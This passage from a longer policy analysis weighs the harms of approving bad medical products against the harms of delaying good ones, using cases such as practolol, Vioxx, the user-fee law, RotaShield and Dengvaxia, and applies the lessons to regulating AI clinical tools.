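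Practolol might still have saved many more lives than it took. Fourteen deaths among 250,000 patients is about one in 18,000, and even if doctors had reported only a tenth of the deaths, the total would be far below 10,000 a year. But most patients could have taken another beta-blocker that could give the same protection without these reactions, such as propranolol, which had been on the American market since 1968. So most of the 10,000 lives could not depend on practolol itself, and Econlib applies the figure to beta-blockers in general.

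That version of the estimate is more defensible. In November 1981 the FDA approved the beta-blocker timolol for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The trial behind the decision had come out seven months earlier, so Gieringer calculates that the review led to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. He also notes that some evidence for beta-blockers already existed in 1974. Counting from that year raises the total to between 45,000 and 70,000 deaths.

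The seven-month figure assumes that every patient who could benefit would have started treatment at once. The seven-year figure also assumes that the FDA should have acted on the evidence from 1974. Doctors could prescribe propranolol for these patients throughout this period, although many were reluctant to use a drug for a purpose the FDA hadn't approved. The delay probably led to thousands of deaths, but the higher figures depend on doctors changing their habits much faster than they usually do.

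The FDA had hesitated mainly because it feared that long-term use of beta-blockers might cause cancer, so it avoided the practolol disaster while worrying about a different harm. A gatekeeper who delays every new product will sometimes avoid a disaster, but this is not evidence that it judges risk well.

The minister who answered for practolol in Parliament recognized that finding such a rare reaction before approval would have taken trials with many thousands of patients, and that the delay would have denied others a valuable drug. He suggested looking for harm more actively after approval, by recording all symptoms in patients on a new drug instead of waiting for a doctor to suspect the drug.

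### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let researchers study the opposite change, faster review. Companies began paying the FDA a fee for each application, and in return the agency agreed to review 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of the others within a year, later reduced to ten months. The average time to approval fell from 28 months in 1987–92 to 16 months under the law's first renewal.

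Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that this extra speed was worth $14–31 billion to companies and patients together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, an earlier working paper by Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), sets out the method. They used data on 662 drugs to estimate how much longer each approval would have taken without the law. They then postponed each drug's expected sales by that amount and calculated how much value would have been lost, including companies' profits and patients' consumer surplus.

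Philipson and colleagues calculated the years of life gained by dividing the dollar value by $100,000, their lower figure for a year of life, not by counting patients who lived longer. At their higher figure of $300,000, the gain falls to between 47,000 and 103,000 years, and the low end is below the 56,000 years lost.

The method could also underestimate the benefits of speed. It assumes that a drug approved later also goes out of use later, so patients overall get the same amount of treatment and lose only by waiting. With this assumption, the loss from slower review in the working paper was just over 1% of the drugs' total value. If a better drug would have replaced the old one on the same date regardless of the delay, patients would get less treatment overall and the loss would be larger.

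To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues took the nine drugs that companies had submitted under the new law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of them under the old system and that none had helped anyone. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm, so they called the result an "extreme upper bound". About 2–3% of approved drugs were withdrawn both before and after the law, but withdrawals are so rare that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

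The death counts came from the FDA's database of adverse events, which relies on doctors, patients and companies to report problems they suspect a drug caused. The nine drugs had 3,252 reported deaths, of which 1,349 were for Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller.

### How one drug reversed the result

Voluntary reporting systems miss most adverse events. Reviews have found that for some kinds of drugs 94% go unreported. Practolol's eye damage was so unusual that specialists eventually recognised it, but a heart attack in an older person with arthritis looks like any other, so few doctors would think to report the painkiller.

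A better way to find this kind of harm is to compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues did this in 2005 with records from Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system. They compared patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers and applied the difference in risk to all American Vioxx prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, 44% of them fatal.

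A recalculation published in 2024 in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* put these figures into Philipson and colleagues' framework. It kept their assumption that each death took away 16.2 years of life and their value of $100,000 to $300,000 for each year lost, with future losses discounted by 3% or 9% annually. For example, 88,000 heart attacks at a 44% death rate gives 38,720 deaths, and multiplying by 16.2 gives 627,264 years of life lost.

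| | Voluntary reports | Kaiser, lower estimate | Kaiser, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from Vioxx | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Years of life lost | 21,815 | 627,264 | 997,920 |
| Discounted cost | $1–5 billion | $32–146 billion | $51–232 billion |
| $31 billion gain minus this cost | +$26 to +$30 billion | −$1 to −$115 billion | −$20 to −$201 billion |

With the Kaiser figures, the estimated effect of the user fee law changes from a gain of $14–31 billion to a loss of $1–201 billion. This calculation favors the law in one respect, because it subtracts the harm from the highest estimate of the gain. It also leaves out people who survived their heart attacks and any unreported deaths from the other eight drugs.

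The estimate of deaths is disputed. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, objected that "these are not real deaths" and that the number came from a mathematical model full of assumptions. Nobody can identify the people who would have lived, and patients elsewhere may have differed from Kaiser's, but any estimate of excess deaths from a common disease has these limits. The alternative figure, from voluntary reports, is almost certainly far too low. The conclusion would also hold even if the estimate were somewhat too high. At $100,000 per year of life and a 3% discount rate, about 25,000 deaths, roughly a third fewer than Graham's lower estimate, would cancel a gain of $31 billion.

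A bigger weakness is that both calculations count every Vioxx death as a harm of the law, which assumes the FDA would have rejected the drug under the old system. The recalculation includes the caveat that this is unclear, because slower review might only have delayed approval. Vioxx was on sale for about five years. If sales were even, a delay that removed one of those years would have prevented about 7,700 to 12,300 deaths. The harm from faster review would then be 125,000 to 200,000 lost years of life, which overlaps with Philipson and colleagues' estimate of the gain. If the evidence against Vioxx had also arrived a year later, the delay might have saved hardly anyone.

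The calculations therefore leave open whether faster review was a mistake, but they show that the harm from a single widely used product can outweigh the benefits of hundreds of others, and that voluntary reporting can miss that harm almost completely.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2012 that FDA approvals bunched up just before the legal deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems after reaching the market. Reviewers may have run out of time to resolve their doubts. Or the drugs that raised more doubts may have taken longer to review, and would have had more problems even without a deadline. If the deadlines are to blame, hiring more reviewers would be a safer way to speed up decisions than setting deadlines, and the user-fee program did some of both.

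### A vaccine in less than a year

The COVID-19 vaccines are the strongest recent example of the benefits of speed. In March 2020 a senior American health official told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. The FDA authorised the first one that December. The government had put about $20 billion into a programme that paid for research, ordered doses in advance and had companies start mass production before approval.

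Mulligan estimates what another six months of waiting would have cost the United States. The simpler method counts only deaths. At 500,000 COVID-19 deaths a year, a six-month delay means 250,000 deaths, of which the vaccine could have prevented 90%. Mulligan values each death at $2.1 million, far below the usual American figure of about $10 million, because those who died were mostly old or ill and had few healthy years left. The resulting cost is $0.47 trillion. The second method accounts for people giving up work, school and other activities to avoid infection, and gives a cost of $0.68–2.05 trillion.

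The higher figures depend on how much the economy would have recovered once people could get vaccinated. Mulligan assumes a gain of 3% to 10% in private production, which affects the result more than the number of deaths does. The calculation also omits the cost of authorising a harmful vaccine, so it can't show how much extra risk the speed would have justified. Still, much of the time saved came from funding and from doing several steps at once, which need not make a product less safe.

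Mulligan also argues that studies of delay should count what people turn to while they wait. A fifth of American adults skipped or postponed care for serious health problems during the pandemic to avoid infection. In 2010, the FDA had the prescription opioid OxyContin replaced with a version that was harder to misuse. Several studies concluded that this pushed many users to heroin and illegal fentanyl, which killed far more people than the change could have saved. Restricting a product can therefore cause harm if the substitutes are more dangerous, as unsupervised chatbots may be.

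### Applying the results to AI

None of the figures for lives lost or saved apply to AI. Researchers could do the calculation for timolol because a trial had measured how many deaths the drug prevented, so they could multiply the yearly benefit by the length of the delay. The trial of AI Consult produced no such number, so nobody can yet say how many patients, if any, a year of delay would harm.

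The problem of detecting harm carries over to AI much better. If a tool advises against giving a child an antibiotic and the child gets worse, the parents and the clinician will probably blame the infection. As with Vioxx, a gatekeeper who relies on complaints or incident reports could miss most of the harm. Graham and colleagues found the harm from Vioxx by comparing the records of patients who took different drugs. Many clinics in underserved settings don't have records like Kaiser's, so more harm could go undetected there than in the American studies. Delay could also be worse, since medicines tend to reach African countries even later than they reached the United States.

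In both drug disasters, most of the time went on finding the problem or deciding what to do about it. Practolol was on sale for four years before the first warning, and Vioxx for five before its withdrawal. A clinic can switch off software in a day, much faster than a company can recall tablets from thousands of pharmacies, but that is of little use if the clinic doesn't know the software should be switched off.

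AI systems also change, unlike drugs. A tablet of timolol approved in 1981 was the same as one from the trial, so every month of delay deprived patients of the same treatment. A clinic that waits a year for an AI tool may get a better model, which makes up for part of the loss. But the evidence also goes out of date, because a trial of one model may be weak evidence about the next. In the early 1980s the FDA took nearly three years on average to approve a new drug. At that pace, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model before the regulator finished its review.

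## Why regulators may weigh the two errors unequally

The formula for the deployment threshold assumes that a gatekeeper gives both harms their full weight. Critics of the FDA have argued for decades that its officials don't, because approving a bad drug can end a career and delaying a good one rarely does. If an official gives false-positive harm w times the weight it deserves, the threshold becomes wH / (wH + B). In the clinic without a doctor, where H was 4 and B was 8, the threshold is 0.33 if w is 1 and 0.67 if w is 4. A tool with a 60% chance of being beneficial passes the first threshold and fails the second.

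### Victims with names and victims without

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* makes the usual argument with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy gravely ill, reporters film him in hospital and interview his parents when he dies. Viewers blame the company and the officials who approved the drug. If he dies because a drug that would have cured him is still awaiting approval, his parents and doctors probably don't know that the delay caused his death. Officials therefore hear mostly about deaths caused by drugs they approved. They also tend to correct bad approvals, because injuries lead to complaints, but nothing happens after a bad refusal that would make anyone reopen the case.

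The same page quotes Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and led its review of genetically engineered human insulin. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is direct evidence of one official's motive but weak evidence of a harmful delay, because the FDA approved the insulin in 1982 after about five months.

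The argument also depends on legislators punishing one error more than the other. Alexander Schmidt became FDA commissioner in 1973 and, according to the Ford Library Museum, immediately faced congressional hearings about complaints from the agency's staff. Critics often quote a remark attributed to him that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the FDA's failure to approve a drug.

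His testimony in August 1974 gives a more complicated picture. The U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974) records that Senator Edward Kennedy opened the hearings by describing two groups of critics, one that thought the FDA was depriving Americans of treatments available abroad and another that thought it was letting unsafe drugs through.

Eleven current and former FDA employees testified the day before Schmidt. By Kennedy's account, they said that managers questioned their judgement only when they disapproved a drug, and that the agency had transferred all of them out of their fields. Schmidt replied that approvals and disapprovals went through the same process, although disagreement naturally led to more discussion. Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, said it was stupid to think that senior officials wanted "another thalidomide weighing on our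 consciences".

The hearing contains evidence of pressure both for and against approval. If the employees were right, managers were pushing for approvals, the opposite of what the critics would predict. But the senators were angry on behalf of reviewers who had suffered for refusing approval, and Crout defended himself by citing his fear of a bad approval rather than a late one.

FDA officials told the GAO that hearings in the late 1960s and early 1970s had made the agency very cautious. In the European countries the GAO visited, regulators didn't have to appear before parliament, and all but Sweden approved drugs considerably faster than the FDA did. The lack of hearings may explain the difference, but so could European governments' greater control over how doctors used a drug after approval. Pressure from Congress later changed, and in 1977 a House subcommittee asked the GAO to investigate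 the FDA's approval process, including whether delays were keeping important drugs from Americans.

Victims of a bad approval are only sometimes easy to identify. They were with thalidomide and practolol, which caused unusual injuries, but not with Vioxx, which caused ordinary heart attacks. Schmidt himself told the senators about diethylstilbestrol, a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage. It didn't work, and it wasn't until 1971 that a researcher showed it had greatly increased the risk of vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. If officials respond to publicity, they will probably be too strict about drugs that might cause strange injuries soon after use, and too lenient about drugs that slightly increase the risk of a common disease.

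### Omission bias

Even officials who could see every victim might not count them equally. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts worse than equally harmful failures to act. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the standard experiment, which Ritov and Baron designed. Participants imagine a disease that kills 10 out of 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that prevents the disease but sometimes kills. A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept the vaccine whenever it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many people refuse it even when it is the smaller risk.

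The bias also appears outside medicine. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants compared acting with failing to act for twelve offences, and judged the omission clearly less wrong in eleven. For euthanasia, they gave average prison sentences of 15 months for the act and 10 months for the omission.

There is less evidence that the bias changes what people do themselves. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports a laboratory experiment on generosity that found no such effect. But it also describes an earlier experiment, by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, that put participants in a position more like a regulator's. A player decided how to divide money with someone else, and a selfish division took effect if the player did nothing. Players were more likely to do nothing when a third person could punish them. They may have expected more lenient treatment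 for failing to act, as an official facing a congressional committee might.

None of these experiments tested regulators, so applying their results to the FDA is an inference. However, *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes the bias as apparently robust in medical decisions. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* extends it to policy, arguing that people overestimate the harm of introducing drugs that improve concentration compared with the harm of rejecting them.

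What counts as an omission also depends on the law. The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so an official who did nothing kept a drug out instead of letting it through. Omission bias would therefore have made officials more cautious after the change, even if their views about drugs had stayed the same.

### The regulator's reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter explains the FDA's caution mainly through its reputation, meaning what doctors, companies, patients, politicians and others believe about its competence and intentions. Much of the FDA's power depends on these beliefs, because doctors and companies defer to an agency they trust. The FDA can reverse a refusal when it gets better data, but withdrawing a drug that has already hurt people is a public admission of failure.

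Concern for its reputation can also make a regulator act faster, because an agency that holds back an effective drug while patients are dying may look incompetent or cruel. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, cite Carpenter's earlier finding that the FDA approves drugs more quickly for diseases that keep patients in hospital longer. Carpenter's account predicts this, but an official who cared only about patients would also approve these drugs faster, since delay does more harm when the disease is severe.

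### How companies affect the error rates

The number of errors also depends on which products companies submit and when. Carpenter and Ting model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run up to two trials, with public results, before it submits the product or gives up. Each trial and the submission cost money. The regulator demands higher quality than the company would, and the size of this gap represents the regulator's caution.

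For example, suppose the regulator wants an expected quality of at least 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company has either a better product or a worse one, and only the company knows which. These illustrative numbers follow the model's rule for updating expectations after a successful trial:

| | Better product | Worse product |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After one success | 0.36 | 0.27 |
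| After two successes | 0.42 | 0.33 |

After one success, the regulator would like to approve the better product and reject the worse one, but can't tell them apart. If three in ten products are of the better kind, those with one success have an average quality of 0.31, so approving them all would be too lenient. When companies submit early, the regulator's best response is to reject just enough of these products that a company with a worse one gains nothing by submitting early instead of testing again. The regulator therefore still approves some worse products and rejects some better ones.

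The cost of testing changes these error rates. A large, experienced company can test cheaply, so if its product is of the worse kind, it is willing to run another trial. The regulator can deter such companies from submitting too soon with few rejections, so it approves more of their early submissions, including more bad ones. Good products from small companies are more likely to be rejected.

After long testing, the pattern reverses. A small company that has kept paying for expensive trials seems to believe in its product, so the regulator approves more of that company's products, including more bad ones. Both patterns can occur even if the regulator's caution stays the same. In the model, more caution reduces bad approvals and increases wrongful rejections, but a regulator's record of errors isn't enough to measure its bias.

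Carpenter and Ting tested some of these predictions on American drug approvals, assuming that companies that had developed more drugs had lower testing costs. Among the drugs in a sample of 1,071 that had experienced makers and long testing, a one-standard-deviation increase in experience was associated with a fall of nine percentage points in the share later withdrawn in at least one rich foreign country. The evidence for the opposite pattern among drugs with short testing was much weaker, and was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs, using a different measure of error.

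The researchers couldn't run the same test on wrongful rejections. Most drugs approved abroad eventually reach the United States, and nobody can know which good drugs every country has turned down. Of the 16,723 drugs in the data that had reached human testing, companies had submitted only 2,789 for approval. Some of the others may have been good drugs whose makers expected a refusal. This supports the critics on one point, since victims of false-negative harm are hard to count even for researchers looking for them.

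### Pressure to approve

Patients who know what they are missing can make a delay visible. The Cato Institute recounts that during the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, activists stormed the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs. The Epilepsy Foundation of America persuaded the FDA to make a manufacturer apply for approval of sodium valproate, which patients in Switzerland could already get. In both cases the patients had a diagnosis, an organisation and something specific to ask for. People with an undiagnosed disease, or one for which no drug is yet in sight, have no such advantage.

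The Cato Institute also describes the case of Richard Pazdur, who had run the FDA's cancer drug office since 1999 and had a reputation for obstruction. After his wife developed ovarian cancer in 2012, he called himself a "regulatory advocate" and approval times for cancer drugs fell. Knowing someone who was waiting for treatment may have influenced him. But Congress also created a faster route for promising drugs that year, so his wife's illness may not explain the shorter approval times.

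Companies have strong reasons to press for approval too. When Congress introduced user fees in 1992, the FDA estimated that each extra month on the market earned a company an average of $10 million per drug. The agency agreed to use the fees to hire 600 more examiners. Depending on fees could make an agency more eager to satisfy the companies that pay them. However, Carpenter and Ting found some evidence that shorter approval times went with fewer bad approvals. The result was significant for only one of their two measures of bad approvals, the share of drugs that failed to enter at least five rich foreign markets. Companies may have stayed out of those markets for commercial reasons.

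Politicians can push for approval as well. In February 2026 a letter from Rep. Auchincloss's office alleged that the FDA's political leadership had made the decisions in a new priority programme almost entirely by itself. In April Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026) alleged that the programme had fast-tracked three psychedelics because of a text message from the podcaster Joe Rogan to President Trump. Both claims come from a political opponent. FDA officials today also can't assume that Congress will punish a bad approval. According to BioCentury's *In an eventful year, Makary hasn’t faced Congressional scrutiny* (2026), the commissioner had largely avoided congressional hearings during his first year, with the support of Republican committee chairs.

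### Whether AI has the same bias

The argument about drugs depends on products staying off the market until an official approves them. Most AI systems don't need approval before release, and even AI Consult fell outside the scope of Kenya's device regulator. A government therefore allows a system by doing nothing, and an official who wants to stop it has to take an action that others can criticise. If omission bias affects officials at all, it should make them more tolerant of false-positive harm from AI than from drugs. Developers also earn money by releasing systems and may bear little of the harm to patients. This reasoning is based on incentives, not measured error rates, but it suggests that the bias with AI is often towards allowing harmful systems rather than blocking useful ones.

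Some gatekeepers are still in a position like the FDA's. A health minister who approves a clinical tool, or a donor who funds it, can expect blame if the tool kills a child. A ministry could be too cautious about a tool even when its developer is not cautious enough.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine a proposal to create an approval agency for the most advanced AI models. They define approval regulation as certain required tests combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They doubt that simply copying the drug system would work, because the product is hard to define and the probabilities of harm are hard to estimate. Some harms could also spread from one system or user to others, and responsibility is divided among several organisations. With AI Consult, for instance, an agency would have to decide whether a change to OpenAI's model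 or to Penda's instructions created a new product. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, and think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

An approval agency would also make withholding the default, and so give AI regulators incentives like those of drug regulators. If Carpenter and Ting's model holds for AI, and developers test for only a short time before seeking approval, bad approvals should be more common among large developers and wrongful rejections among small ones. A small company making a tool for a language or disease that large developers ignore could then struggle to get it approved. This is speculative, because the model leaves out competitors and monitoring after approval, and nobody has tested it on AI.

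In underserved settings, people harmed by an AI tool and people harmed by the lack of one may both go uncounted. If a child dies of pneumonia because a clinic lacked a tool that would have caught a clinician's mistake, the family will probably blame the illness, just as they would if the tool had given bad advice. Bad approvals would then not tend to get corrected, contrary to what critics of the FDA assume. Ministries and donors would probably rely on what they can see, such as the tool's cost and the number of clinics using it, which are poor measures of whether patients are better off.

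## Late medicines in poor countries and the question of a separate risk standard

The lag between Britain and the United States came largely from one agency's rules. Medicines reach sub-Saharan Africa later still, and much of that delay occurs before companies apply to African regulators. The FDA approved the HIV drug tenofovir in October 2001, and it soon became a standard treatment in rich countries. By early 2006 its manufacturer had registered it in only five sub-Saharan countries, according to *Coming together to improve access to medicines*. Even in South Africa, a fairly large market, the company didn't apply until late 2005.

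### Where the years go

Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues (2016), in *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, studied 205 vaccines and medicines for infectious diseases. These products usually go through three steps. The maker first registers the product in one country, which for nearly all new drugs is a rich one with a strict regulator. The World Health Organization (WHO) then checks its quality, safety and suitability for poor countries, a step called prequalification. Aid agencies such as UNICEF generally won't buy a product without either prequalification or a strict regulator's approval. Finally, each country's regulator has to register it.

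From the first application to registration in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries, the process typically took four to seven years.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Prequalifying a medicine that a strict regulator has approved | 4 months |
| Prequalifying a vaccine that a strict regulator has approved | 16 months, including 9 waiting for the maker's answers |
| Prequalifying a generic medicine from an emerging market | 27 months, including 16 waiting for the maker's answers |
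| National registration in sub-Saharan Africa | 1–2 years |
| Gap between a new drug's first and last applications | 52 months |
| Gap between a vaccine's first and last applications | 78 months |

The gaps between applications are the longest delays in the table. Even if African regulators had approved every product on the day they received it, the last country would have waited more than four years for a new drug and more than six for a vaccine. Companies were slow to apply because they expected to earn little in these countries and each country required its own version of the paperwork. Regulators caused part of the gap by demanding a certificate, which often arrived late, that a rich country had registered the product.

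After receiving an application, many regulators repeated laboratory tests and factory inspections that better-equipped agencies had already done. They sometimes said they needed to check that they were getting the same product, which is a reasonable concern. But WHO assessors who visited 26 African countries found severe shortages of qualified staff, so repeating these reviews occupied people who could have been looking for harm in products already on sale.

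Ahonkhai and colleagues, who worked at the Gates Foundation, based the national registration times on a subset of products, and the wait in the last of 20 countries is longer than in a typical one. Registration also doesn't guarantee that a product reaches clinics. WHO's *Global use of rotavirus vaccines recommended* refers to a traditional lag of 15 to 20 years between a new vaccine's introduction in rich countries and its availability in poor ones, so price and funding probably matter more than registration. Much of the resulting false-negative harm happens without any gatekeeper deciding that the product is too risky.

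### Using another regulator's review

Regulatory reliance means using another agency's assessment instead of repeating it. Switzerland, Singapore and Mexico already shorten their reviews of some products that American or European regulators have approved. WHO's records give a rough idea of the time this saves. Its medicines team accepted much of strict regulators' work and took 4 months, while its vaccines team repeated much of that work and took 16. But the vaccines team spent 9 of those months waiting for manufacturers, and some vaccines lacked data that poor countries needed, so reliance may explain only a few months of the difference.

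WHO also shares its prequalification reports with national regulators through a scheme called collaborative registration. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains that the company submits the dossier that WHO approved, and the regulator commits to deciding within 90 days of receiving WHO's reports. A decision usually takes one to two years, so meeting the deadline would save at least nine months. *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* counts 403 registrations through the scheme since 2013, but that number doesn't measure how much sooner patients got the medicines.

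The best example is MenAfriVac, a meningitis vaccine. India's regulator licensed it in 2009 with technical help from Canada's. WHO prequalified it and shared its reports with African regulators, several of which approved the vaccine in 2010. More than 215 million people have received it, and meningitis cases fell steeply. Few products have so much organised demand behind them, so the system usually works more slowly than this.

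Prequalification seems to protect quality too. In a 2008 survey cited in *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines*, 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed to meet standards, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. Some of this difference is probably because better manufacturers are more likely to apply for prequalification.

The European Medicines Agency has assessed medicines for use outside the European Union since 2004, under a procedure now called EU-M4all. The agency works with WHO and with regulators from the countries concerned, who know the local diseases. The procedure's effect on delay is hard to isolate, because the agency's opinion doesn't authorise sales in those countries and their regulators still have to decide. *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* credits WHO prequalification with helping Zimbabwe to approve two products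 quickly.

A 2019 treaty created the African Medicines Agency to harmonise regulation across the continent. The agency began operating in October 2025 and inaugurated its technical committees a year later, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). By then 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). The agency's director-general writes in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that it won't replace national regulators. The agency is too new to have had much effect on delays. *Charting a new course* recommends that the agency examine Africa's reliance on WHO prequalification, which some see as a barrier to newer treatments, since countries that rely on WHO's review have to wait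 for it.

One of the agency's seven committees covers medical devices and new diagnostic technologies, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Production de médicaments*, so it might eventually review some AI tools. Relying on another regulator's review would help less with AI than with medicines, because a model's accuracy depends on the language patients speak, the diseases they have and what the clinic can do for them. Even medicines sometimes need local evidence. African countries couldn't use one tuberculosis treatment because nobody had tested it in patients with HIV. A shared review could check an AI tool's security and basic performance so that each country doesn't have to start afresh, as WHO's recommendation of software for reading tuberculosis X-rays already does. A ministry would still need to test the tool locally.

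### RotaShield

A review from a rich country can also be wrong for a poor one. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and almost every child catches it by age five. Each year in the late 1990s, it killed 20 to 40 children in the United States and more than half a million in poor countries, where a dehydrated child often couldn't get clean water or a drip.

The FDA approved the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, in 1998. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated children had developed intussusception, a blockage caused by one part of the bowel sliding inside another. MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005) recounts that American doctors had reported ten more cases by May 1999. Health officials first estimated the risk at one in 2,500 vaccinated children, then lowered the estimate to one in 10,000 about a year later. Wyeth suspended distribution in July 1999,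 and an official committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine that October.

The table gives a rough calculation of deaths per million vaccinated infants. In the poor country, rotavirus is assumed to kill 1 in 200 children, a rate that the bioethicist Charles Weijer used in the debate, according to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*. The calculation assumes that the vaccine prevents 80% of rotavirus deaths in the United States and 50% in the poor country, roughly in line with trials of later vaccines. It also assumes that the blockage kills 1% of affected children in the United States and 25% in the poor country. *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age* gives 25% as the upper end for developing countries.

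| Deaths per million infants | United States | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| From rotavirus, without the vaccine | 5–10 | 5,000 |
| Prevented by the vaccine | 4–8 | 2,500 |
| Caused by the vaccine, if the risk is 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 25 |
| Caused by the vaccine, if the risk is 1 in 2,500 | 4 | 100 |

Based on the estimate available in July 1999, the vaccine might have killed as many American children as it saved, although it would also have kept about 10,000 per million out of hospital. The decision was therefore close, and it didn't rest on these numbers alone. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which draws on committee transcripts and interviews, found that officials were also trying to protect public confidence in other vaccines and foresaw the effect on other countries.

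In the poor country, the vaccine would have saved 25 to 100 children for each one it killed. Even if the higher risk were correct and every child with a blockage died, the vaccine would have caused 400 deaths and prevented 2,500.

No poor country adopted RotaShield. At a WHO meeting in February 2000, some health ministers were reluctant to use it, partly because most of its trials had taken place in the United States and Finland. This mattered because oral vaccines often work less well in poor countries. But by the threshold formula, counting only deaths and using the lower risk, a ministry needed only a 1% chance that the vaccine worked as assumed to justify using it. The lack of local data was a good reason to run a trial or start in a few districts rather than refuse the vaccine.

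Politics and money were bigger obstacles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine*, officials in Africa and Asia feared being seen as a dumping ground for a vaccine that a rich country had discarded. At the American price of $38 a dose, the three doses would cost about $46,000 for each life saved in the table's poor country. Even before the withdrawal, MIT Technology Review's *Science Triumphs, Market Fails* (1999) warned that the developing world might wait many years for the vaccine. Wyeth then stopped making it, so a ministry that changed its mind could not buy it.

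Because of RotaShield, GlaxoSmithKline and Merck each tested a new rotavirus vaccine on 60,000 to 70,000 infants. Mexico approved GlaxoSmithKline's in 2004, and both vaccines were widely licensed from 2006. WHO at first recommended them only for rich and middle-income countries and asked for further trials in poor ones. It extended the recommendation to the whole world in 2009, ten years after RotaShield's withdrawal. *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011) reports that, as of July 2011, no low-income country had added either vaccine to its national programme. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* (Burke, Tate and Parashar, 2021) reports that 106 countries, across all income levels, had done so by March 2021.

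The newer vaccines are safer. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* estimates one extra bowel blockage per 46,000 vaccinated children, and predicts that in 135 poorer countries the vaccines would prevent 74,000 deaths and cause 201. In the table's poor country, the lower risk would mean about 5 deaths from the vaccine per million children instead of 25. Waiting for a safer vaccine therefore avoided about 20 deaths per million children, but vaccinating without the wait could have prevented about 2,500.

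Bhan and Green think the failure to test and use RotaShield in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths. With half a million rotavirus deaths a year, a vaccine that gave 50% protection would have saved 2.5 million lives over ten years, but only if almost every child had been vaccinated from the start. Price and slow uptake make that very unlikely. If a tenth of the children had received it, the vaccine would still have saved about 250,000 lives.

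### Dengvaxia

The Philippine government deployed Sanofi Pasteur's Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, before anyone knew about a serious risk it carried. Dengue is a mosquito-borne disease caused by a virus with four types, and a second infection with a different type is more likely to be severe than the first. In trials in ten countries, severe dengue was 93% less common over 25 months among vaccinated children aged 9 to 16 than among those who received a placebo.

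There was already a warning sign in the first three years, when more vaccinated children aged two to five went into hospital with dengue than children on the placebo, although the difference could have been chance. The researchers had taken blood before vaccination from only some participants, so they couldn't tell whether the problem was the children's age or that fewer of them had already had dengue. Regulators licensed the vaccine for children aged nine and over, and WHO recommended it only where dengue was very common.

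The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren aged nine and ten against dengue in 2016. In November 2017, Sanofi announced results from a new blood test that could mostly distinguish past infection from vaccination. The results showed that children who had never had dengue were more likely to become severely ill if they had been vaccinated. *Dengue Vaccine*, a set of American recommendations from 2021, suggests that the vaccine acts like a silent first infection, so the child's first real infection is as dangerous as a second one. By the time the government suspended the programme, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

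Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, estimated the balance from the trial results. They assumed that 15% of vaccinated children, about 125,000, had never had dengue. The table shows the risk of severe dengue over five years, where 1 is the risk for an unvaccinated child who has never been infected.

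| | Share of children | Risk without the vaccine | Risk with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected | 15% | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| Infected before | 85% | 2.76 | 0.44 |

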